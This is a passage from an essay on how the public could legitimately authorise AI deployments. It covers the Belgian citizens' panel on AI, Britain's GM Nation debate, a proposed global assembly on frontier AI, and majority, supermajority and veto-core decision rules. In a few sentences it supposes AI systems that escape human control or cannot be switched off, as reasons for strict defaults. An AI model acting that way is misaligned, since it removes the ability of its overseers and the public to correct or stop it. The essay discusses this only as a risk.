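Belgium's government held a larger panel during its term in the rotating presidency of the EU Council. According to the Belgian presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organizers sent 16,200 letters, received 1,170 positive replies and chose 60 members. The panel met over three weekends between February and April 2024, and only three members dropped out.

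The organizers tried to recruit people who usually don't take part. They sent half the letters to people in less favorable social and economic circumstances, aimed for a third of the members to be between 16 and 25, paid each member 320 euros and provided child care. Even so, 47 percent of the members had some higher education, above the target of 41 percent.

The panel started with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, and the members then chose the themes. The organizers suggested that they discuss how AI might develop in the EU instead of recommending what governments should or should not do, because specific advice could soon be out of date. That worry was reasonable, but the suggestion steered the panel away from yes-or-no decisions.

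The members approved nine messages. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, suggested a "robot tax" as one way to pay for retraining, and asked the EU to lead on global agreements. They wanted humans to make the final decision in medicine, but could accept a machine's decision in war if people controlled the input data and remained responsible for the result.

The Belgian report says that members approved the messages almost unanimously, and it summarizes the reasons for the few abstentions and votes against. One member thought that making the polluter pay for AI's energy use would mainly punish research. Another agreed with a message but abstained because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate. None of the recorded dissenters rejected AI itself.

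That may be because no such people took part. Members' average rating of the statement that AI has many useful applications was 4.9 out of 5 before the first session and 5.0 by the end, which leaves no room for anyone who firmly disagreed. Such close agreement before anyone had heard the evidence suggests that the volunteers were friendlier to AI than the country was, although a person can think AI useful and still oppose it on principle.

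Over the three weekends, trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 and worry about AI development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Belief that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, although the members' own message on work warned of unemployment and lost pay. Perhaps they came to think that good policy could prevent those harms. The organizers concluded that the figures confirmed the "transformative nature of citizen panels". But they too had no control group, and they rightly added that the figures apply only to the members.

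The panel came too late to influence the EU's main AI law. Negotiators had settled the text of the AI Act before the first weekend, and EU governments gave it final approval on May 21, 2024, four days before the ceremony where members were to present their results. The organizers had arranged for officials, companies and civil society groups to respond at the ceremony, which is a much weaker commitment than promising to adopt or formally answer each message. The members asked decision-makers to do "their share of the work", and said they were surprised that the Belgian media had taken so little interest.

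### Giving objectors a place in an assembly

Organizers could reserve seats for objectors. If they had balanced the Swiss panel by attitude, about 12 of the 40 seats would have gone to people with a negative view of AI. For a small minority, organizers would have to reserve more seats than its numbers justify, much as the Belgian organizers did for young people. Giving four of 40 seats to a group that makes up 2 percent of the population would ensure that the other members heard from it, but would also give it five times its proportional share of the votes. Organizers could address this by publishing the votes of the reserved seats separately. They would still have to decide who counts as an objector, and some people might claim to be one to get a seat.

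Objectors can also appear as witnesses. An experienced campaigner or a theologian will probably make the case better than a randomly chosen member who shares the objection, and adding a witness doesn't distort the sample. But witnesses leave before the members draft the proposals. Organizers usually choose the witnesses, so it would be fairer to let the objecting groups nominate their own.

A minority report would let members who lost a vote explain their objections in their own words, as dissenting judges do. The recommendation would stand, but readers would learn whether the dissenters disliked the wording, thought the risk too high or rejected the whole project. Publishing the report with vote counts from secret ballots takes little effort and is the most useful of these remedies for judging a claim of public consent. It can't help a minority that has no members on the panel, so organizers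 would need to combine it with reserved seats or witnesses.

### Britain's "GM Nation?" debate

In 2003 the British government asked the public whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Anyone could join the debate, and the government separately recruited small groups of people with no particular involvement in the issue. Researchers can therefore compare the views of motivated objectors with those of a group closer to a cross-section of the public.

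Public concern had led to a moratorium on commercial GM crops, and the government needed a policy. It commissioned a scientific review, an economic review and a public debate, "GM Nation?". The debate's official purpose, according to Gaskell's *Science policy and society* (2004), was to give the government information about the public's views "to inform decision making". Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, its official but independent evaluators, say the government pledged to take lay perspectives into account alongside those of its experts. The government was therefore asking the public for advice. Malcolm Grant, who chaired the debate's steering board, said in The Open University's *The GM Nation review* that the board wanted something different from the usual "half-listen exercise".

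The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes how the UK's 2003 public debate on genetically modified crops worked. Workshops of ordinary people first identified the issues. Six regional events that summer then led to hundreds of local meetings, and the public returned about 37,000 feedback forms. Meanwhile, ten recruited groups, which excluded anyone with significant prior knowledge of or involvement in the controversy, met twice, two weeks apart, and their members looked into the subject for themselves between meetings.

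Coghlan (2003), in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, reported that observers at the open meetings counted five opponents of GM crops for every supporter or neutral person, and that groups such as the National Federation of Women's Institutes had urged their members to attend. Just over half of the active participants did not want GM crops in Britain under any circumstances.

The 77 people in the recruited groups were less certain than the open participants. They also opposed early commercial growing, but wanted a delay for more tests and firm regulation rather than a permanent ban. They thought GM technology might help developing countries, which most open participants denied. After two weeks of reading and discussion, they saw more promise in medical uses but were also more worried about the risks and more convinced that nobody knew enough about long-term health effects.

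Learning about GM crops therefore made people warier, whereas the Swiss and Belgian panels became more favorable to AI. The technologies differ, in that people can try a chatbot and find it useful but can't try a GM crop in the same way. The settings also differed, because the GM groups found their own information while the organizers of the AI panels chose the speakers and demonstrations. According to Coghlan, much of what the GM groups found was secondhand and came from interested parties. So informing the public about a technology may increase either support or opposition.

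The steering board used the recruited groups to argue that the general public was not completely different from the activists. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed this in a letter to Nature, and the organizers then played the claim down. After the debate ended, the evaluators commissioned a survey from the pollster MORI. According to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), 36 percent of respondents opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it, and about two in five did neither. The evaluators concluded that the debate had failed to engage the wider public beyond those already involved, and that outright opposition was probably lower than the debate's findings indicated.

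The open meetings still reflected the direction of public opinion, since opponents also outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one in the survey. Of the survey's respondents, 85 percent thought that too little was known about the long-term health effects to make a decision. The meetings did overrepresent people who wanted a permanent ban. A minister could fairly have discounted the size of the crowd, but could not fairly have concluded that the silent majority was in favor.

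In March 2004 the government announced that it had found no scientific case for a blanket ban on GM crops. It opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested in large farm trials, because the way farmers managed them had harmed wildlife. It approved one type of GM maize in principle, with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it weeks later, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Britain was left without commercial GM crops, as the objectors had wanted, although the government had not accepted their demand.

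Many participants suspected all along that the government had already made up its mind. The farm trials explain most of the decision, so it is hard to tell what difference the debate made. The Open University criticizes the lack of a clear or agreed link between the debate and government policy, which fed participants' cynicism. Ministers could have reduced this cynicism by saying beforehand how they would weigh the public's views against the trials.

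### A global assembly on the pace of frontier AI

The Swiss and Belgian panels discussed how to live with AI. In September 2026, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed an assembly on how fast companies should develop the most powerful systems in an essay titled *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already publicly called for slower improvement of AI models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed with him within hours.

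Landemore and Tang argue that agreement among the companies is not enough, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down would give the other an advantage. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game theory problem that comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag and will go after a hare only if he doubts that the others will stay.

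A small increase in trust can change what every company does. Suppose, for example, a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing ahead is worth 4, and slowing down while a rival races is worth nothing. The company should slow down if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will do so is above 40 percent. If it has four rivals and thinks each is 75 percent likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only 32 percent, so it races. At 80 percent each, the chance is 41 percent, so it slows down.

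Landemore and Tang conclude that the hunters need assurance more than coercion. This requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Amodei and Altman had both promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access, which would help with verification. But evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply. The witness would be a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

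*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already argued for selection by lot in AI governance. Other groups want something similar. Citizens' Track on AI, for instance, campaigns to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the center of international AI governance. In an August 2026 essay, Landemore suggested the United Nations as the natural convener of a global assembly. Its conclusions would bind governments only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce them, but governments that ignored them would damage their reputations and might lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies.

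The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a government values winning alone more than a shared slowdown (say, at 12 instead of the 4 in the example), it will race even when it is certain the others would slow down. Some officials in Washington and Beijing may well see it that way, and then a witness can only report the cheating. Landemore and Tang could answer that a lead in a technology that might ruin everyone, including the leader, isn't worth 12. Whether governments agree depends on how dangerous they think AI is, and an assembly might help change their minds.

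A global assembly of 200 members drawn in proportion to population would include about 35 people from India, 34 from China and eight from the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based. American politicians could easily dismiss the result, and members from countries that punish dissent might not feel free to speak. The organizers could give some countries extra seats, but that would make the assembly less representative of humanity, and its representativeness is the main reason to trust it as evidence of public views.

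### Whether outsiders have to defer blindly

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that letting assemblies decide would require everyone else to defer blindly to the members. An assembly begins as a rough cross-section of the public. Its members then learn and deliberate, and many change their minds, which is the purpose. By the end, their views may differ from the public's. People outside the assembly haven't heard the evidence, so they can't check whether they would have changed their minds too. If the recommendations take effect, those people must obey a decision that nobody has persuaded them to accept.

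The Belgian figures illustrate her point. The panel's members became much more trusting of AI over three weekends, and hardly any journalists were there to explain why. Belgians who shared the panel's initial distrust could reasonably ask why the members' change of mind should count as their own. Having people of their age and province on the panel doesn't answer the question, because they never chose those members and can't vote them out.

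Lafont objects to using assemblies as a shortcut to avoid persuading the rest of the public. She would still let them challenge existing policy and start a wider debate, for instance by showing that people who study a particular law tend to turn against it.

Landemore replies that citizens already defer to elected politicians, who resemble them less than assembly members do and often bargain in private. She would also keep an assembly open to the public, so that people outside it can read its reasons, contest them and, ideally, vote on its conclusions. In her August essay, she wrote that deliberative legitimacy rests on "justifications humans can relate to and evaluate", and proposed combining national assemblies with referendums where possible.

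This is a good reply to the charge of blindness, because people who can read the arguments and the vote counts don't have to take the result on faith. It is less convincing on deference, because voters can remove a government they regret electing but not an assembly that has already disbanded. If a referendum follows, nobody has to defer to the assembly, but the authorization then comes from the referendum.

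Ireland has combined a citizens' assembly with a referendum. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair considered the country's constitutional near-ban on abortion. Its published ballot results show that 64 percent of members voted to make abortion lawful without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee examined the assembly's recommendations, and in a 2018 referendum 66 percent of voters voted to remove the ban. The assembly's advice was close to what the country wanted, but the authority for the change came from the referendum, in which opponents of that advice could campaign and vote.

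An assembly's support doesn't guarantee the public's, though. After another Irish assembly recommended changes to the constitution's articles on the family and on women's duties in the home, the government put amendments to a vote in March 2024, with wording that differed from the assembly's. Voters rejected both, with 68 percent against the family amendment and 74 percent against the one on duties in the home. Supporters of a national assembly on AI in Ireland can cite the abortion case as a model, but only if parliament or the voters make the final decision.

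### Advice, evidence and authorization

An assembly is best at giving advice. The Swiss members suggested policies that no pollster had offered them. Decision-makers can judge the merits of a proposal, such as a levy on job losses, regardless of how the members were recruited.

An assembly is usually weaker evidence of what an informed public would think than a good deliberative poll is. It has fewer members, rarely has a control group, and produces a joint text that can hide the members' disagreements. Publishing ballots and minority reports would make assemblies better evidence. Neither the Swiss nor the Belgian panel can show that informed people accept AI, because the organizers asked what should be done about AI and never asked members to vote on a particular deployment.

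An assembly can authorize a deployment only if a body entitled to decide has given it that power beforehand, and none of the assemblies described here had it. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests a more modest role, in which an assembly either sets limits before an emergency within which officials may act quickly, or reviews afterward whether institutions acted legitimately. Setting limits in advance would suit AI, since a government may have only days to respond to a dangerous model and no time to consult anyone. The limits would still need a law to make them binding.

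An assembly also disbands, usually within months, while companies keep releasing new AI systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy should pay more attention to enduring publics than to temporary panels. Churches, unions and campaign groups are less representative than a panel chosen by lot, but they will still exist when a company breaks a promise. A principled objector is also more likely to find lasting allies in these groups than among 40 strangers who met for two weekends.

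## Choosing a decision rule: majority, supermajority or minority veto

To authorize an AI deployment, a parliament, a referendum or an international body needs a decision rule that turns the participants' separate views into one decision. If 60 percent of voters want a company to release a powerful system, majority rule permits the release but a two-thirds rule prevents it. Anyone who says that a vote gave the public's permission therefore has to defend the rule as well as the vote count.

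### The case for majority rule

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that only majority rule meets a short list of conditions for choosing fairly between two options. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, set out the conditions as follows:

- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- It treats voters alike, so only the number of votes on each side matters.
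- It treats the options alike, so if everybody switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Gaining votes never hurts an option.
- When the options are tied, one voter changing sides breaks the tie.

In a group of 100, a rule that treats all voters alike and both options alike must call a 50–50 vote a tie. If one person then changes sides, the option with 51 votes must win. Further votes can't hurt that option, so it also wins with 52 or more, which is majority rule. A two-thirds requirement doesn't treat the options alike, because "build" would need 67 votes and "do not build" only 34.

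Under certain assumptions, majority rule also gives people what they want more often than other rules do. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, imagined a committee member who can be disappointed in two ways: a proposal she supports fails, or one she opposes passes. He assumed that members vote independently, each is equally likely to vote yes or no, and all issues matter equally to everyone. In a committee of five where three votes decide, each member gets her way in 11 of every 16 votes. Requiring four votes would reduce that to 10 in 16, and requiring unanimity would reduce it to 8.5 in 16. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that simple majority is the best rule for a committee of any size. Straffin (1977), in *Majority rule and general decision rules*, reached a similar result, but found that other rules can do equally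 well when the number of voters is even.

A third argument concerns respect. People disagree about what justice requires, and somebody's view has to prevail. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that giving citizens an equal say publicly treats them as equals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy. He thinks a person who loses the vote and disobeys the result claims a greater right than others to shape the world they share. This argument doesn't depend on the majority being correct, so it can give the losers a reason to comply with a decision they think is wrong.

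### A bloc of 30 that always loses

Rae's assumption that people vote independently is often false. Suppose it were true, and 100 people made ten decisions by majority vote, with each person equally likely to take either side of each issue. Each person could expect to be on the winning side about 54 percent of the time, and the chance of a particular person losing all ten votes would be about one in 2,300.

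Now suppose that 70 of the 100 always vote one way and 30 always vote the other. The 70 win every vote and the 30 win none. The average person wins 70 percent of the votes, more than before, so majority rule still does well on average, but that average no longer describes what any individual can expect. If the two blocs took turns in proportion to their size, the 30 would win three decisions out of ten and the average would fall to 58 percent. Many people would accept the lower average so that the 30 could win some decisions.

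The average also counts every win and loss equally. If each issue matters more than two and a third times as much to each of the 30 in the minority as to each of the 70 in the majority, the minority loses more in total than the majority gains.

Voters have an incentive to form blocs. Rae calculated that if three members of his five-person committee decide their position by majority among themselves and then vote together, each gets her way in 12 of 16 votes instead of 11. The two outsiders drop to eight of 16, the same as if they had no vote. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, found that majority rule is often best for people who don't yet know which side they will be on, but that when preferences are correlated, another rule is sometimes better for everyone.

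The 30 are a persistent minority, a group that stays on the losing side decision after decision. Christiano thinks their situation undermines democracy's authority over them even when the majority means well. A majority can sincerely try to treat an Indigenous people justly and still never agree with them about what just treatment is. The minority then lives in a world that other people have arranged, and everyone can see that its basic interests are repeatedly set back. Since he bases democratic authority on treating people publicly as equals, he concludes that institutions should be designed to prevent persistent minorities. He also thinks no outcome should leave a group's interests below some threshold.

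Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, accepts the problem but disputes this diagnosis. The persistent minority has the same votes and liberties as everyone else, and may lose only because its interests happen to cluster together. If democracy loses authority because this minority fares so badly, it should also lose authority when other groups are badly treated, such as migrants or prisoners given excessive sentences. Ten would choose among democratic procedures partly by how well they prevent grave injustice. This is persuasive because a long run of defeats matters much more when the losers have a lot at stake.

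People who object to superintelligence are not obviously a persistent minority in Christiano's sense. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and each can win on taxes or foreign policy with other allies. Ten describes such cross-cutting interests as the usual protection against permanent defeat. But these interests protect objectors less well if AI enters schools, hospitals and workplaces, because losing the argument about AI could then mean losing on many subjects at once. They also give no protection against an irreversible deployment, such as a system that nobody can switch off, because winning a later election would not undo it as it could undo a tax rate.

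### Wicksell and the price of agreement

Requiring everyone to agree would protect every minority. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed something close to this for public spending in 1896. *Quotation of the Day 2232* (DBx, 2017) reproduces a passage in which he calls it "a blatant injustice" to make people pay for an activity that doesn't serve their interests. According to *The Impossible Unanimity* (Filoso, 2026), Wicksell's underlying idea was that legitimacy has to come from rules that free individuals could accept.

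Wicksell wanted legislators to vote on a project together with the taxes to pay for it. According to *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009), he thought unanimity would guarantee that each person benefits in proportion to what she paid. Suppose a project costs 10,000 dollars and would be worth 170 dollars to each of 60 people and 20 dollars to each of the other 40. An equal tax of 100 dollars would make the 40 worse off, so they would vote no. If the 60 pay 160 dollars each and the 40 pay 10, everyone gains 10 dollars and can agree. If the project were worth only 150 dollars to each of the 60, the benefits would total 9,800 dollars and no division of the cost could satisfy everybody. Under majority rule, the 60 could still pass it with the equal tax.

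This method could help with objections to the terms of a deployment. For instance, a company whose system replaces translators could pay for their retraining. It doesn't work for people who object on principle, because no payment would change their minds, and probably no payment could make up for a risk to everyone's life.

Unanimity also protects whoever has the legal right at the start. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed Wicksell's idea into a general theory of decision rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they consider a factory that pours smoke over nearby homes. They suggest a plan everyone could accept, in which the residents pay taxes to subsidize the factory's smoke-control equipment. The residents pay because the factory was free to pollute. Likewise, if AI companies start out free to build whatever they like,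 unanimity would require the public to pay them to stop. If the companies start out needing permission, they would have to offer the public something in return for it.

### The cost of being overruled and the cost of deciding

Buchanan and Tullock ask which decision rule a person would choose before knowing what decisions lie ahead. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter on Econlib, contains their main argument, which is that she should minimize the total of two burdens: the harm from decisions others impose on her, and the time and effort of reaching agreement. The more people who must agree, the less often others can impose a harmful decision on her, and under unanimity they never can. But agreement also takes longer, and the time and effort rise sharply near unanimity because every remaining voter can hold out for a better deal.

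The figures below are invented, for a group of 100 people.

| Votes required | Cost of being overruled, ordinary issue | Cost of deciding | Total, ordinary issue | Total if being overruled costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 2,005 |
| 67 | 10 | 8 | 18 | 1,008 |
| 90 | 3 | 30 | 33 | 330 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The best rule is 67 votes for the ordinary issue and 90 for the dangerous one. Buchanan and Tullock likewise recommend something near unanimity when a decision could take away people's basic rights or property. Their example is zoning boards that need nearly all the neighbors to agree before changing what an owner may do with a piece of land. They see nothing special about a bare majority and think 51 percent is hardly better than 49. They also acknowledge in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, also on Econlib, that a person who cared only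 about the cost of deciding would choose a dictator.

Not every high-stakes deployment needs near-unanimous support, because the cost of deciding includes the benefits people lose when they fail to agree. Supporters of advanced AI think those benefits are enormous, and if the cost of deciding also rises a hundredfold, 67 votes is again the best rule. Under this theory, a very demanding rule is best only if an unwanted deployment would be much worse than a missed one. That is plausible when the danger is human extinction, but much less so when it is a bad hiring tool.

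Buchanan and Tullock's theory also applies poorly to persistent minorities. It assumes that people don't know which side they will be on, and they say it has little relevance to a society divided into predictable coalitions, one of which already has the advantage. Someone who knows she will oppose every advance toward superintelligence has no reason to accept a rule designed for people who expect to win some of the time.

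### What happens when nobody reaches two-thirds

A supermajority rule needs a default, the option that takes effect if no other gets enough votes. For AI, the default may be that companies can't build without permission, or that they can build until somebody stops them.

| Public opinion | Two-thirds needed to permit building | Two-thirds needed to forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for, 30% against | Built | Built |
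| 60% for, 40% against | Not built | Built |
| 40% for, 60% against | Not built | Built |
| 30% for, 70% against | Not built | Not built |

Under a two-thirds rule, the default stands whenever both sides have more than a third of the vote. In Bryson Gillette's 2026 poll, 58 percent opposed building superintelligent AI. That would be enough to prevent it if companies needed permission to build, but not if opponents had to pass a ban.

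Most countries let a company do what the law doesn't forbid, so supermajority requirements for new laws usually protect developers. Goodin and List mention the US Senate's rule that closing debate takes a three-fifths vote. Where that rule applies, 41 of the 100 senators can block a ban on superintelligence. A campaigner who wants a supermajority requirement to protect the public has to specify that it applies to permission to build superintelligence.

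Goodin and List prove that no rule can combine three features people might want: treating both options alike, choosing a winner whenever the votes aren't exactly equal, and giving a minority a veto. Majority rule lacks the veto, and an ordinary supermajority rule doesn't treat the options alike. Goodin and List develop a third rule, in which each option needs the same supermajority and neither wins if both fall short.

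Requiring a high threshold both to approve and to ban something works only if what happens in the meantime is acceptable. For example, a government might approve a mild drug only when it is 90 percent certain that the drug works, and ban it only when it is 90 percent certain that the drug does more harm than good. Otherwise, shops can sell it as a folk remedy without approval. A medical AI could similarly stay in supervised trials while the public remains divided. There is no such middle course for a system that might escape human control, because a company either builds it or doesn't.

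The choice of threshold also implies a judgment about how bad an unwanted deployment is compared with an unwanted delay. Rae noted that a conservative would mind unwanted change more than unwanted delay. Requiring two-thirds support for deployment minimizes the total loss if each opponent loses twice as much from a deployment as each supporter loses from its rejection. If each opponent loses nine times as much, the threshold should be 90 percent.

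The best argument for making "do not build" the default is that some deployments can't be reversed. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since patients may die waiting for a cure, but the society that delayed still exists and can change its mind. That may not be true after a catastrophe. For most products the default should be to allow them, because people are generally free to make and sell things that don't seriously endanger others.

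Some defenders of democracy also criticize supermajority rules. *When Should the Majority Rule?* argues for a "robust but minimalist" set of limits on majorities, and *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026) objects to institutions that systematically let partisan minorities thwart electoral majorities. Both accept limits that protect rights. Their objection is strong against requiring a two-thirds vote for every AI regulation, but weaker against requiring two-thirds approval before anyone exposes the whole public to a risk of death.

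### Three reasons to withhold collective consent

Another approach would let people rule out unacceptable options before anybody chooses the best one. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical version. A British project on combining people's safety preferences for AI helped fund the work. Each voter ranks the options and marks those she finds acceptable. The rule then produces a list of permitted options, which may include all of them or none, and somebody chooses from that list later.

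They call the result "collective consent", though it resembles authorization more than consent in the strict sense, because a person can find an option unacceptable and still see it on the list. They give three reasons to keep an option off:

- Too few people approve of it.
- It imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority.
- A clearly better option is available.

An approval threshold requires an option to win approval from a set share of voters, say half or 90 percent, whatever they think of the other options. But it counts only how many voters approve, so it can't distinguish 30 people who mildly dislike an option for unrelated reasons from 30 who all consider it the worst on the list.

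For the second, Dong and colleagues propose the disapproval veto core, adapted from work by the economist Hervé Moulin in 1981. A group can block an option if none of its members approve of it and

share of options that every member prefers to it > 1 − the group's share of voters.

Roughly speaking, a united quarter of the voters can strike out the worst quarter of the list.

For the third reason, they compare options in pairs, much as the AI Policy Institute's poll did, but give extra weight to whether people find each option acceptable. If everyone approves of at least one option, the comparison removes every option that somebody rejects.

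### Who writes the list of options

Suppose a legislature considers five policies on superintelligence: building without rules, building under safety standards, building only in a public laboratory, a ten-year pause and a permanent ban. A minority wants the ban and approves of none of the three building options. All its members rank building without rules below the other four policies, which make up 80 percent of the list. Under the formula, they can block building without rules if 0.8 is greater than 1 minus their share of voters, so they need more than 20 percent of voters.

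A minority of 25 percent can therefore strike out its worst option. A group needs more than 40 percent to strike out its two worst options, and more than 60 percent to strike out all three forms of building. The rule protects objectors from the version they fear most, but people who object on principle want to prevent every version.

With only two options, build or do not build, the minority loses this protection. Objectors prefer one option out of two, or 50 percent of the list, so they need more than half the votes, which would make them a majority.

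Now suppose someone adds a sixth policy, building with only a voluntary code of conduct, which the minority thinks is almost as bad as building without rules. The 25 percent can still block whichever of the two they all agree is worse, because that now takes only 16.7 percent. Blocking the other as well takes more than 33.3 percent. Before the addition they could rule out essentially unregulated building, but now a version of it remains. If they consider the two equally bad, they can't block either, since no member strictly prefers one to the other.

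Dong and colleagues also propose an approval-weighted version, which compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who approve of the option instead of with the whole electorate. A group can block an option that none of its members approve of if

group size ÷ number of people who approve of the option > 1 − share of options that every member prefers to it.

This rule eliminates every option that fewer than half the voters approve of. The table shows how large a united minority must be to block options under each version of the rule if everyone else approves of them.

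| Options on the list | What the minority wants to block | Veto core | Approval-weighted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | The worse one | Over 50% | Over 33.3% |
| Five | The worst one | Over 20% | Over 16.7% |
| Six, including the near-copy | The worst one | Over 16.7% | Over 14.3% |
| Six, including the near-copy | Both near-copies | Over 33.3% | Over 25% |

The approval-weighted version does give a minority some protection when there are only two options. Thirty objectors out of 100 fail to block building if the other 70 all approve of it, because 30 ÷ 70 is less than a half, but they succeed if only 59 approve. The same protection applies to people who reject "do not build". If 60 people find only building acceptable and 40 find only not building acceptable, each side can block the other's option, which leaves nothing on the list, and the default applies again.

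The near-copy also defeats the approval-weighted version. A minority of exactly 25 percent could not block both forms of lightly regulated building, though 26 voters out of 100 could. Objectors could also manipulate the list. If it contained one form of building and nine lengths of pause, just over 10 percent of voters could block building under the veto core.

Whoever writes the list of proposals can therefore change how large a minority must be to block a deployment, without changing the formula or any votes. A company that puts several versions of its own plan on the ballot weakens its opponents' veto. A legislature that used this method would need an independent body to write the list. That body would need to take nominations from supporters and opponents, and have a way to merge proposals with nearly the same effects. Its decisions about which proposals to merge would be controversial,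 so it should publish its reasons before voting begins.

### Tests on AI ethics data

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. CoVal, collected by OpenAI researchers, is the most relevant to AI. Its participants ranked four chatbot responses to each ethical prompt and could flag any they found unacceptable. The tests used 319 prompts for which at least one participant had flagged a response.

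In 50 of the 319 cases, a majority threshold permitted at least one response that a united minority could have blocked under the veto core. In 52 cases, the veto core permitted a response that fewer than half the participants approved of. This can happen when many people dislike a response but can't agree on which others are better. The approval-weighted version avoided both problems and permitted about as many responses as the majority threshold.

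At least one response had every participant's approval in 175 of the cases. In these cases, the majority threshold and both versions of the veto core usually also permitted responses that at least one participant had rejected. Adding the pairwise comparison to the approval-weighted veto core removed those responses.

The veto core did much worse on data from nine political elections, where it always permitted at least one candidate most voters rejected. In the typical election, the least popular candidate it permitted had only 4 percent approval. Majority approval also sometimes failed minorities badly. In 37 of 60 simulated decisions about which patients should receive kidneys, based on a survey of 301 people, majority approval permitted an option the veto core would have blocked.

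The approval-weighted version has no failures in the tests because its definition rules them out, so the tests mainly show how often the other rules fail in practice. The CoVal results also depend on treating every response that a participant didn't flag as one she approved of. Flagging was optional, and some participants may not have bothered, so the lack of a flag is poor evidence of approval. The calculations also assume that people vote honestly, but a group that understood the formula might exaggerate its objections to gain a larger veto.

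### Matching the rule to the deployment

Three features of a deployment should determine the decision rule. A majority can correct its mistake if the deployment is reversible, but permission for an irreversible one should require more than a bare majority. If a deployment can go ahead for some people or places and not others, those who object don't need to stop it for everyone else. And if the harm falls mainly on a minority, that minority needs more power over the decision than its share of a general vote gives it.

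Rae quotes Rousseau's advice that more urgent decisions should need smaller majorities. Rousseau also thought that graver questions should come closer to unanimity. A decision about a dangerous AI system can be both urgent and grave. The two principles are compatible if the rule makes it easy to stop a system and hard to start one. As a precedent for letting a minority start a process, Rae cites the US Supreme Court, where any four of the nine justices can require the court to take up a case. A minority of regulators could similarly trigger a safety review.

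For worldwide risks, a double majority would avoid giving every small country a veto. Goodin and List describe one in the 2003 draft European constitution, under which some decisions needed the support of two-thirds of the member states, representing three-fifths of the population. A similar rule for AI, shown in the table's sixth row, would first need a treaty.

| Deployment | Reversible? | Divisible? | Who bears the harm | Suitable rule | Reason |
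|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional writing assistant | Yes | By person | Mostly its users | Individual choice, under ordinary laws | People who object can decline to use it |
| Driverless taxis | Mostly, since a city can withdraw them | By city | Local road users and drivers | A majority in each city | Voters can correct a mistake, and other cities can choose differently |
| AI tutors in public schools | Mostly | Partly, by school | Pupils, including those whose parents object | Approval-weighted veto core, with several designs on the list | A minority can rule out the worst design without stopping the rest |
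| AI that decides welfare claims | Partly, since claimants may lose their homes before anyone corrects an error | Hardly | Claimants, who are a minority | A majority of voters and a separate majority of claimants | Most voters bear little of the risk, and claimants may be too few to use a general veto |
| Public release of a model that could help people make biological weapons | No, since nobody can recall the copies | No | Strangers anywhere | At least two-thirds support, with "do not release" as the default | A delay can end later, but a release is permanent |
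| Training a system that might escape human control | Possibly not | No | Everyone, including later generations | Two-thirds of countries with three-fifths of the world's population, and "do not build" as the default | No country may take the risk for the others, and no small country can veto |
| Emergency shutdown of a dangerous system | Usually | Sometimes | The company and its users | One regulator's order, followed by a majority vote on whether to continue it | Waiting for a vote could be disastrous, while a mistaken shutdown can end quickly |

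## Judging which objections carry weight

Decision rules count objections regardless of the reasons for them. Under a two-thirds rule, a voter who fears that an AI system will kill her children counts as much as one who dislikes the company's chief executive. Equal counting protects people from officials who want to discount their opponents, but some objections seem to deserve more weight than others.

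Whether an objector's reasons matter depends partly on the kind of permission at stake. David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, gives two examples in *Truth and Despotism* and the chapter that follows it in his book *Democratic Authority*. A person who refuses sex settles the matter, however irrational her reasons may be, because nobody has to justify withholding consent in this strict sense. But suppose a man objects to letting Black people vote because he believes they are hostile aliens from another planet. His objection does not make the voting law illegitimate, since a fair procedure can authorize a law despite it.

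A high-stakes AI deployment resembles both cases. It can endanger a person's life without her permission, but stopping it also affects everyone who wants it, so her refusal can't settle the matter as easily as a refusal of sex does. Estlund concedes that he has no argument against the view that any actual objection makes a law illegitimate. He assumes it is false, and so must anyone who thinks governments may enforce laws that some people oppose.

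### Three tests for objections

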